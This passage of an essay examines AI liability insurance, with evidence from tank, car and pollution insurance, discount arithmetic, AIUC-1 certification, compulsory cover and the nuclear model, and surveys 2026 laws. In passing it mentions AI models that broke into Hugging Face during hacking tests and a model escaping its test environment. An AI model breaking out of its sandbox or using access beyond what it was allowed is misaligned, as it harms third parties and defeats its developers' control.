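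The study compares private insurance with flat-fee state cover, so it doesn't show whether private insurance does better than liability alone. Michigan also started with the most leaks and the oldest tanks, which left more room for improvement. But this can't fully explain Michigan's improvement, because its leak rate then fell below Illinois's in most years. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) address the comparison with liability more directly in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They find that fines after a leak give small firms too little reason to take care, because those firms can escape the fines by going bankrupt, and that insurance can correct this.

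Car insurance offers evidence that monitoring can make drivers safer. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied more than a million drivers insured by one US company between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking, and good results earned a lower premium later. Drivers' claims were about 30 per cent lower while the company monitored them than afterwards, after allowing for changes in claims among drivers without a device.

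Only 10 to 20 per cent of new customers completed the monitoring, and those who refused might have been less able or willing to change how they drove. The improvement also ended when the device was removed. A deployer might likewise supervise its agents closely before a yearly audit and less closely afterwards, so an insurer would do better to monitor all year.

Insurance can also make policyholders less careful. China introduced pollution liability insurance in stages, so *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) could compare firms that the scheme had reached with firms that it had not. Firms put significantly less effort into treating water pollution once the scheme reached them, though the drop was smaller where the authorities supervised firms strictly.

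Cassidy, Wu and Zhang found a better result in Shenzhen, which required electroplating and circuit-board manufacturers to buy pollution cover. *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026) compares these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city. The requirement reduced environmental violations by 0.48 a year per firm, or 72 per cent. Only about half of the firms bought the insurance, but the uninsured firms improved too, apparently because they expected future premiums to depend on past violations. Officials may also have watched the chosen industry more closely, which could have deterred some violations. An earlier version of the study found that insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, probably because being insured made them less careful (moral hazard).

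In the successful cases, the insurer could easily observe something closely related to risk, such as a tank's age or a car's speed, and policyholders expected to pay less if they improved it. The tank insurer could also usually trust its customers' records, because a station that hid a leak faced a government fine of $11,000 a day. Some AI precautions, such as a spending cap or a rule that staff must approve drug orders, are as easy to check as a double-walled tank. A model's willingness to deceive its users is much harder to observe, and companies can keep most AI incidents private.

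### Will AI premiums reward safety?

Schwarcz and Wolff predict that AI insurers will base premiums mainly on a company's size and industry, as most cyber insurers do. Such premiums can keep an insurer solvent, but a developer that spends more on safety will pay the same as before. Assessing each customer's systems properly would require expensive experts, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers competing for a fast-growing market to avoid that cost.

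They also doubt that insurers know which safeguards to reward. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 per cent of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of the breached companies had no access controls for their AI systems. The second figure gives insurers a reason to demand access controls only if companies without a breach were more likely to have them. If 97 per cent of those companies had none either, the controls made no visible difference.

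The forecast is more convincing for deployers than for leading developers. An insurer that spent 6 per cent of each premium on assessment would have about $1,000 to examine a deployer that paid $17,100. For a developer that paid $18 million, it would have more than $1 million, enough to hire specialists for months. There are also few leading developers, so an insurer could afford to study each one.

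Trout's best reply is that insurers can set conditions instead of adjusting prices, as cyber insurers did when they required multi-factor authentication. For example, an insurer could have required proof before each of Anthropic's hacking tests that the test environment had no open internet connection. This condition would be easy to meet, and an engineer could verify it in minutes.

But conditions have limits. An insurer can demand only safeguards that someone has thought of, and a rival may win the customer by demanding fewer. CSIS points out that insurers currently can't tell whether customers actually have the controls they claim. A developer that can pay claims itself can also reject the conditions and go uninsured.

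Trout also argues that crude prices still restrain the industry, because premiums rise with the scale of a company's activity even if they ignore its precautions. This is true in principle, but the effect on a large developer would be tiny. If it paid $30 million a year on revenue of $40 billion, and premiums rose in proportion to revenue, each extra dollar of sales would add less than a tenth of a cent to its premium. Revenue is also a poor measure of dangerous activity. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in testing and had no customers, so a premium based on sales would not have discouraged the tests. Trout and colleagues themselves write that insurers who can't model a technology's risks accurately "can't effectively incentivize good behavior".

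His third reply is that specialist insurers and mutuals do better than general insurers. A specialist can spread the cost of expertise over many similar customers. In a mutual, the policyholders pay for each other's accidents. If five developers owned a mutual equally, a $2 billion payout for one member's mistake would cost each of the others $400 million, so they would have good reason to insist that every member use proper safeguards.

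They would also be competitors, and might refuse to let each other examine their most valuable systems. Trout says no single policyholder would control the mutual's board, which protects the mutual from one reckless member but does not prevent all five from agreeing on standards that are too low. Trout's main precedent is nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. But nuclear plants also have a strong public regulator, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement is due to insurers. The reply is promising but untested for AI. It is still stronger than the argument about crude prices, because members of a mutual would have both the expertise and the motive to check each other's work.

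### What a discount is worth

Even accurate premiums will do little to change developers' behaviour if the discounts are small compared with the cost of safety measures. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that car insurers often give 20 per cent off to owners who install Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. The table applies the same discount to AI cover, using Trout's estimate that insurers would charge leading developers 6 to 10 per cent of the policy's limit.

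The table uses yearly revenue of $40 billion for the developer because OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The deployer is a wholesaler that uses an ordering agent and has revenue of $20 million.

| | Developer, $300 million limit | Developer, $2 billion limit | Deployer, $1 million limit |
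|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | $18–30 million | $120–200 million | $17,100 |
| 20% discount | $3.6–6 million | $24–40 million | $3,400 |
| Discount as a share of revenue | 0.009–0.015% | 0.06–0.1% | 0.017% |

The developer would earn the value of the discount in about an hour on a $300 million policy, and in five to nine hours on a $2 billion policy. The larger policy is hypothetical, since Trout doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million. They might also charge less for each extra million of cover.

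The deployer's discount is also a tiny share of its revenue, but it could easily change what the deployer does, because a spending cap costs $500 a year and would earn a discount of $3,400. The incentive depends on how large the discount is compared with the cost of the precaution, as it did for the owners of fuel tanks.

Developers have some cheap precautions too. A discount of $3.6 million could pay for a team to secure test environments or review agents' logs. But the decisions that matter most for large accidents can cost far more. Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year, and a new model would raise it by 5 per cent. Delaying the model's release by one week for more tests would cost about $38 million in sales. The discount on a $300 million policy would make up for roughly one day of delay, and the discount on a $2 billion policy for four to seven days. The developer would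 lose less in profit than in sales, so the discounts could offset somewhat longer delays than these figures suggest.

A premium could still be a stronger financial incentive than some laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the act caps penalties at $1 million for major incidents, including ones that kill more than 50 people. The smallest developer discount in the table is more than three times that amount, and the developer could earn it every year.

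An insurer can apply much more pressure by refusing cover than through premiums, but only if the developer needs the policy. A small vendor may lose customers without one. A developer with billions of dollars in cash can carry the risk itself or set up a captive, an insurer it owns, which would put little outside pressure on it.

### Lawyers and shared research

A liability insurer wants to reduce what it pays, and it can do that by preventing accidents or by paying less for each one. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $10 million a year in claims against a developer. Better testing would cost $1 million and prevent a fifth of the accidents, saving the insurer $2 million, so it has reason to fund the testing. But suppose that, for another $1 million, lawyers could cut payments by 60 per cent by defeating claims or settling them for less. Expected payments would fall to $4 million, and testing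 would then save only $0.8 million, less than it costs. The insurer would fund the lawyers but not the testing, so the accidents would continue and their victims would receive less.

Poor records can have the same effect. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to use lawyers, as cyber insurers do, to keep findings out of later lawsuits, and to demand safeguards that look good in court without making a system safer. Trout sees the same danger, and reports that in some cyber cases, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been attacked. An AI developer might stop keeping a list of its agents' near misses because a victim's lawyer could use it to prove that the developer knew about a flaw. Its engineers would then lose the information they needed to fix the flaw.

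Both sides of the debate therefore favour laws that make companies disclose incidents. Trout would also make developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of carelessness, so their lawyers could no longer win by arguing about fault. The lawyers could still dispute what caused the harm, which would be easier if logs were missing.

Insurers have a better record with research that benefits a whole industry. Suppose a reliable way to keep agents inside their test environments would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million in liability. A developer that funded the work alone would lose $6 million while its rivals copied the result, so none would do it, even though the five together would save $20 million. A disaster caused by one developer would also damage every developer's reputation, and each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it.

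An insurer that covered three of the five developers would save $12 million in claims, enough to pay for the research. But if policies are renewed every year, a rival that had spent nothing on the research could offer the safer developers a lower price before the first insurer had recovered its costs. Insurers have sometimes avoided this problem by funding research together. When electricity created new fire hazards, they paid for Underwriters' Laboratories, which developed standards and certified products. AI insurers could do the same, although they would first need to cover enough of the market to benefit.

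### Certificates for AI agents

AIUC has started with its own standard, AIUC-1, for companies that sell AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor checks the vendor's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful answers or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests each quarter, so it goes out of date more slowly than a yearly questionnaire.

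The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet it by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing its procedures, and still sell an agent that orders the wrong goods. An insurer that gave the same discount for this certificate as for one covering the product itself would be treating good management as proof of a safe product.

The vendor normally pays for its own audit, so an auditor that fails too many vendors may lose customers to a more lenient one. Insurance can reduce this conflict of interest if the company that sets the standard also pays the claims, because a lax standard would then cost it money. The protection is weaker if the company earns a commission on each policy while another insurer bears the losses. An insurer could also choose the auditor and add the audit's cost to the premium.

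Vendors may care more about the certificate than about any discount. Trout and colleagues report that smaller AI vendors buy insurance to reassure large business customers, and must adopt the safeguards that insurers require. A certificate that helped a vendor win one hospital contract worth $200,000 a year would be worth almost 60 times the deployer's $3,400 discount. But customers will mostly reward protection against harm to themselves, not to third parties such as Hugging Face.

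No published evidence yet shows that agents with an AIUC-1 certificate cause fewer or smaller losses. Car insurance shows what such evidence could look like. In Jin and Vasserman's study, drivers with monitoring scores in the best fifth had about 60 per cent fewer claims after the device was removed than unmonitored drivers, and those in the worst fifth had about 40 per cent more. The insurer therefore knew that its scores predicted later claims.

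A similar test for AI would need many policyholders. Suppose uncertified deployers have a 2 per cent chance of a loss each year and certification halves it. An insurer would need to follow about 2,300 deployers of each kind for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But careful companies might be more likely to seek certification, so certified companies might have fewer losses even if certification had no effect. The insurer could avoid this problem by offering free certification to a randomly chosen half of its new customers and comparing the two halves' claims.

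## Should cover be compulsory, and for whom?

Insurers can inspect developers and charge them for risk only if developers buy policies, and a developer with billions of dollars in cash can go without insurance. Governments could make cover compulsory, as they already do for drivers, oil companies and nuclear plant operators, with mixed results.

### What a mandate could repair

A mandate can reach judgment-proof firms, which otherwise have little reason to insure. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance this person expects to pay only $1,000 of it. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, so fewer people will take the risk for a small gain. If the insurer can see how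 careful its customers are, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point takes $500 off the premium, whereas it would save an uninsured person only $100 in expected damages.

A mandate also keeps safe firms in the pool. In the earlier example, half of all deployers had expected losses of $20,000 and half had $60,000, and the safe firms refused to pay the average premium of $40,000. Each safe firm values the cover at $30,000, so if everyone had to buy it at the average premium, each safe firm would lose $10,000 and each risky firm would pay $20,000 less than before. Deployers as a group would gain, but the safe firms would subsidise the risky ones. The insurer would still need some way to tell them apart.

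Developers that underestimate a danger are the least likely to buy cover voluntarily. The developer in the earlier example expected only $20 million of harm from an early release that would earn it $30 million. If it had to buy cover at the accurate price of $50 million, it would drop the release. Trout adds that a mandate would give insurers more reason to invest in prevention, because a policyholder that became safer could not then cancel its cover.

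Weil and Arnold warn that compulsory cover doesn't work without liability, so exemptions, federal laws that override state law, and weak enforcement could all undermine a mandate.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Some of the best evidence on compulsory cover comes from Texas, where small oil and gas companies often went out of business and left the state to seal their old wells. A 2001 law required every operator to have a bond or similar security. An insurer that sells a bond promises to pay for the clean-up if the operator doesn't, and can then try to recover the money from the operator. Insurers set the price based on a company's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

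*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures the rule's effects using state records. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence, in a month the state had already assigned. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that had bonds with that of firms that didn't need them yet, in the same month and at the same oil price. The table draws on the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. "Smaller firms" are the smallest 80 per cent, most of which had revenue below about $1 million a year.

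| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of the smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry | 28% in the first year of the rule, up from 17% the year before |
| Share of the largest fifth leaving | 7% in both years |
| Oil and gas output of smaller firms | Down about 5% |
| Wells abandoned by smaller firms that left, per site | Down 76% |
| Smaller firms' violations of water protection rules, per site | Down 33% |
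| Blowouts per active drilling rig, whole state | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, so the rule worked partly by driving out firms that had been profitable only because someone else paid for their damage. The blowout figures are the weakest evidence, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms. The industry disliked the rule, and the head of a trade association complained in Lawson (2003), *TAEP's Mills trying to bring stability to Texas independents*, that bonds and higher costs were "putting many small operators over the edge".

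The gains did not last. In April 2026, Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reported more than 12,000 wells without a known or solvent owner, up 37 per cent in a year. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, put the clean-up cost at a record $202 million and blamed deeper wells and higher costs as well as the growing number of wells. The size of a bond depends on how many wells a company has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, so it can easily fall below the cost of sealing them.

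Large companies may also be selling old wells to avoid paying to seal them. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of four states by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, and those transferred to small firms were the least likely to be sealed. An AI developer could similarly pass a risky model to a thinly funded subsidiary or customer. A mandate would need to prevent this, and to raise the required cover as the possible damage grows.

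The Texas study is more relevant to small deployers than to leading AI developers. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and insurers had plenty of experience with it. The study can't show whether a mandate would make a rich company more careful about a disaster that has never happened.

### Requiring assets instead

Instead of requiring insurance, a law could make firms hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell shows that requiring insurance is better if insurers can see how careful each firm is, because poorer firms can then operate and still pay for their risk. If insurers can't see this, compulsory insurance can make firms less careful.

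Suppose a firm with $500,000 might cause $1 million of harm, and can cut the yearly chance from 15 to 10 per cent by spending $24,900. Without insurance, the precaution saves the firm 5 per cent of $500,000, or $25,000, so it is just worth buying. If the law requires the firm to be able to pay the full $1 million, it must buy about $588,000 of cover for about $88,000, which leaves it with $412,000 to lose. The precaution then saves only $20,600, so the firm stops taking it. A rule that firms must hold at least $500,000 would not have changed this firm's care, and would have kept out poorer firms that had even less reason to be careful.

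Some precautions, such as a switch that stops a runaway agent, limit the size of an accident rather than its likelihood. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* finds that when precautions work this way, it can be best to ban anyone who could not pay for the harm, since they may gain nothing by limiting it.

Whether leading AI developers should have to hold enough assets or buy insurance depends on why they might take too little care. Most of the laws Shavell examined let a firm with enough money go uninsured, which makes sense if the only problem is that some firms can't pay. Trout objects that rich developers may still race each other or underestimate the risk of rare disasters. An asset requirement would not address either problem, nor would it bring in anyone from outside to inspect their work.

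### The nuclear system

Owners of American nuclear plants have had to carry cover since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, the plant operator's cover pays victims of an accident even if a supplier was at fault. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts of cover for 2025.

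| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in total |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | Not fixed |

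If a nuclear accident caused $5 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million and owners would pay about $47 million per reactor. The first two layers of cover, from insurers and reactor owners, grew from $12.8 billion in 2018 (Congressional Research Service, 2018) to $15.5 billion by 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), even though the number of reactors fell from 102 to 95.

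The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2 per cent of its $500 million limit. Trout expects a much higher rate for catastrophic AI accidents, at 6 to 10 per cent.

One group of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the first-layer cover. Its nuclear engineers inspect plants, and it adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. Operators also have reason to watch each other, because all of them pay for a serious accident, and they do so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body with its own inspectors. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the public regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

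The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 showed that insurers in the first layer could pay quickly. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By 2003, when the last lawsuit ended, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including the $25 million settlement mentioned earlier.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay for damage above it. The cap's value to operators depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. If a reactor had a 1-in-1-million chance each year of a $100 billion accident, the damage above the cap would have an expected cost of about $84,000 a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about $8.4 million, several times the premium. Supporters reply that investors would not have built plants without a cap, and that an operator facing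 $100 billion in claims would go bankrupt anyway. The second point is a good one, because victims can get far more from the owners of 95 reactors than from one bankrupt utility.

Even with its liability capped, a nuclear operator has a financial reason to prevent a meltdown, which would destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars to it. An AI developer lacks this incentive because it would still have its model after a disaster the model caused.

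### Applying the nuclear rules to AI

In 2024 Trout proposed similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A law would define them by criteria such as the cost of the damage, the kind of technical failure, or harm to critical infrastructure. The model's developer would be strictly and exclusively liable and would have to carry insurance. Its liability would be capped, perhaps at around $200 billion, because Trout doubts that a higher cap would lead developers to take more care.

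Making one party liable saves legal costs and lets insurers put all their capital behind one policy. But it also removes any reason for deployers to help prevent the accident, so it suits a model that escapes during testing better than an agent that a power company has connected to its grid. The cap is $200 billion, but Trout thinks a company could buy at most $20 billion of commercial cover. Victims would depend on the developer's assets or the government for the rest.

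AI differs from nuclear power most in how hard it is to prove what caused the harm. A blogger, aashishreddy, argues that the path from a failed reactor to its victims is easy to follow, whereas an AI model might contribute to a biological attack through several steps. The attacker might have asked three models for help, used a textbook for the rest and deleted the records. Strict liability would not help victims who could not show which model mattered. The blogger suggests requiring developers to be more open, so that courts can reconstruct events, and letting courts presume causation in some cases. Nuclear harm can also be hard to trace, because a tumour could have other causes, but it is at least clear which reactor failed.

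There are also far fewer AI companies to share the cost of an accident. If five developers had to provide the $15 billion that the operators of 95 reactors provide now, each would owe $3 billion after another's accident.

### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

In his 2025 article, Trout compares two ways of writing a mandate.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
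| Required cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Harms | A wide range, but insurers may exclude catastrophes | Named catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with high financial ratings, and no captive that insures just its owner |

He expects the broad version to achieve little. Several insurers would compete to sell cover, spend little on studying each customer, and wait to see what losses occurred. The largest developers would insure through captives, which they own, so no outsider would have money at stake in their safety. Insurers would exclude the worst disasters if they could.

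Trout prefers the narrow version because an insurer that could lose $2 billion on one customer would have to study that customer closely. But he doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million, so a law requiring $2 billion could stop the development of advanced AI because nobody would sell the policy.

He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. This is a pool that regulators can force insurers to join. Its premiums would be higher because, unlike a mutual, it does not return its surplus to members. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, who have most of the relevant expertise.

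Forming a mutual would not create much new money. If five developers each paid $120 million to $200 million a year (6 to 10 per cent of a $2 billion limit), the mutual would need two to three years without a claim to collect $2 billion. Until then, members would have to put in capital or agree to pay after an accident, as reactor owners do. The main advantage over five separate captives is that members would put pressure on each other.

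A single insurer might also hold safety back. Where liability depends on carelessness, courts often judge a company against its industry's normal practice. If the insurer paid for research that raised that standard, its other policyholders would look more careless and it would face more claims. Trout therefore wants strict liability to go with the mandate.

### Mandates for deployers

Neither version suits a clinic or warehouse well when its AI agent injures someone. Motor insurance is a closer model. In 1927 Massachusetts became the first state to require drivers to carry liability cover, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. Drivers often injure strangers and often can't afford to compensate them, and insurers have enough claims to price the risk.

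Driverless cars meet the same conditions, and some places already have a mandate for them. California requires companies that test or deploy them to show that they can pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. It requires ordinary drivers to carry only $30,000 of cover for injury to one person. A minimum that low would cover less than 1 per cent of the stroke patient's $5 million loss.

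Lawmakers could extend such rules one sector at a time, starting where agents can injure people and a licensing system already exists, as in hospitals, pharmacies and road haulage. Many of these businesses must already carry liability insurance. The simplest mandate would bar insurers from excluding harm caused by AI from that cover. Premiums might rise, but no business would need a second policy, and nobody would have to decide whether the AI or a clerk had caused the harm.

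The case for compulsory cover is weaker where an agent can harm only the deployer's own customers. Shavell argues that it tends to be undesirable in such cases if customers understand the risk. Patients rarely know which software their hospital uses, so they need more protection than a company that has negotiated a contract for an ordering agent.

### The objections

A mandate costs small firms more than the harm they are expected to cause. Of the ordering deployer's $17,100 premium, only $10,000 pays for expected losses. If an agent would earn a small firm $14,000 a year, compulsory cover would make the firm give up the agent, even though the benefit exceeds the expected harm. This is a reason to exempt low-risk uses, such as an agent with a small spending cap, but not every small firm, since small firms are the least able to pay their victims.

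Compulsory cover also lets insurers decide who may use a technology. CSIS describes how the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports in 2012 by denying insurance to the tankers, which could not dock at most ports without it. If the law required AI cover, an insurer could stop a company from operating by refusing to sell it a policy, and voters could not remove the insurer. States addressed this problem in motor insurance by making insurers share the drivers none of them wanted to cover. A similar scheme for AI deployers would need premiums high enough that the riskiest ones did not join just to have others subsidize their cover.

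For leading developers, compulsory cover may be intended partly to let insurers block a release by refusing to insure it. If no insurer will cover a new model at any price, a government might reasonably want to know why before the developer releases it. But insurers might refuse because they don't understand the technology or have run out of capital, neither of which makes the model dangerous. A government could start by requiring a limit that insurers already sell, perhaps $300 million, and raise it on a published schedule while the developers set up a mutual insurer.

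Trout's biggest worry in principle is the objection that private inspection might replace public regulation, leaving governments with no expertise of their own. He replies that the two can help each other, and that insurers have sometimes pressed governments to require safety devices such as airbags.

Insurers might also lobby for limits on what victims can claim. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that insurers influenced American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s. This finding is less reassuring about a mutual insurer owned by some of the world's richest companies.

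### Laws and proposals in 2026

Governments have done more to encourage AI insurance and check AI systems than to require cover. The European Parliament came closest to a general mandate in October 2020, when it asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with liability of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission left this out of its 2022 proposal, which it later withdrew. The EU's AI Act requires the private bodies that certify high-risk systems to have insurance, but not the companies that make those systems. In July 2026 the EU delayed the Act's high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

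In Britain, compulsory motor insurance extends to self-driving cars, but there is no equivalent for AI in general. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the rule described earlier that the insurer pays first, so CSIS is wrong to say that the Act makes manufacturers strictly liable.

China wants insurance to speed up the use of AI. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. The guidelines name AI as a priority and call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilots in three regions. A state-controlled insurer, PICC, already sells cover for generative AI that infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation. These measures increase the supply of insurance but don't require anyone to buy it, and CSIS reports nothing in them that would reward safer developers.

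American lawmakers have concentrated on outside checks. Several of their measures use independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to test AI systems.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Signed in June 2026 | Licenses up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027; courts may give weight to their findings |
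| Illinois frontier AI law | Signed in July 2026 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and hire outside auditors |
| Ohio House Bill 628 | In committee in August 2026 | Courts presume that a verified company is not liable for the harms the check covered |
| California Senate Bill 813 | Pending in summer 2026 | Protects certified systems from some liability |
| Great American AI Act | Draft released in June 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million must hire a licensed verifier every six months |

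The federal draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, it would also override state laws on developing AI models, which could affect the Illinois law.

CSIS does not propose compulsory insurance either. It wants a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one pilots have used to report near misses since 1976. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily, in return for confidentiality and some protection from enforcement, while a law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. CSIS argues that AI incident reports would rarely help attackers. This is true of a report about an agent that misread an invoice, but a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could be very useful to a criminal.

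CSIS would also have state and federal officials map which AI losses insurers exclude, and make insurers state in every type of policy whether it covers AI. Congress would prepare the nuclear-style backstop described earlier, but wait for better data before starting it. Finally, governments would license verifiers. (The non-profit Fathom developed the idea of licensed verifiers and paid for the CSIS report.)

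Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that overrated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that nobody supervised those agencies, whereas verifiers would need a licence and could not own shares in the companies they check. But Congress gave a federal regulator power over the agencies in 2006. And a verifier that owned no shares in a developer would still have a reason to please it, because the verifier would want to be hired again in six months.

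The Ohio bill could harm victims more than a lenient verifier would. A victim could defeat its presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed a serious risk. A verified developer that was merely careless would normally owe nothing, and neither would its liability insurer.
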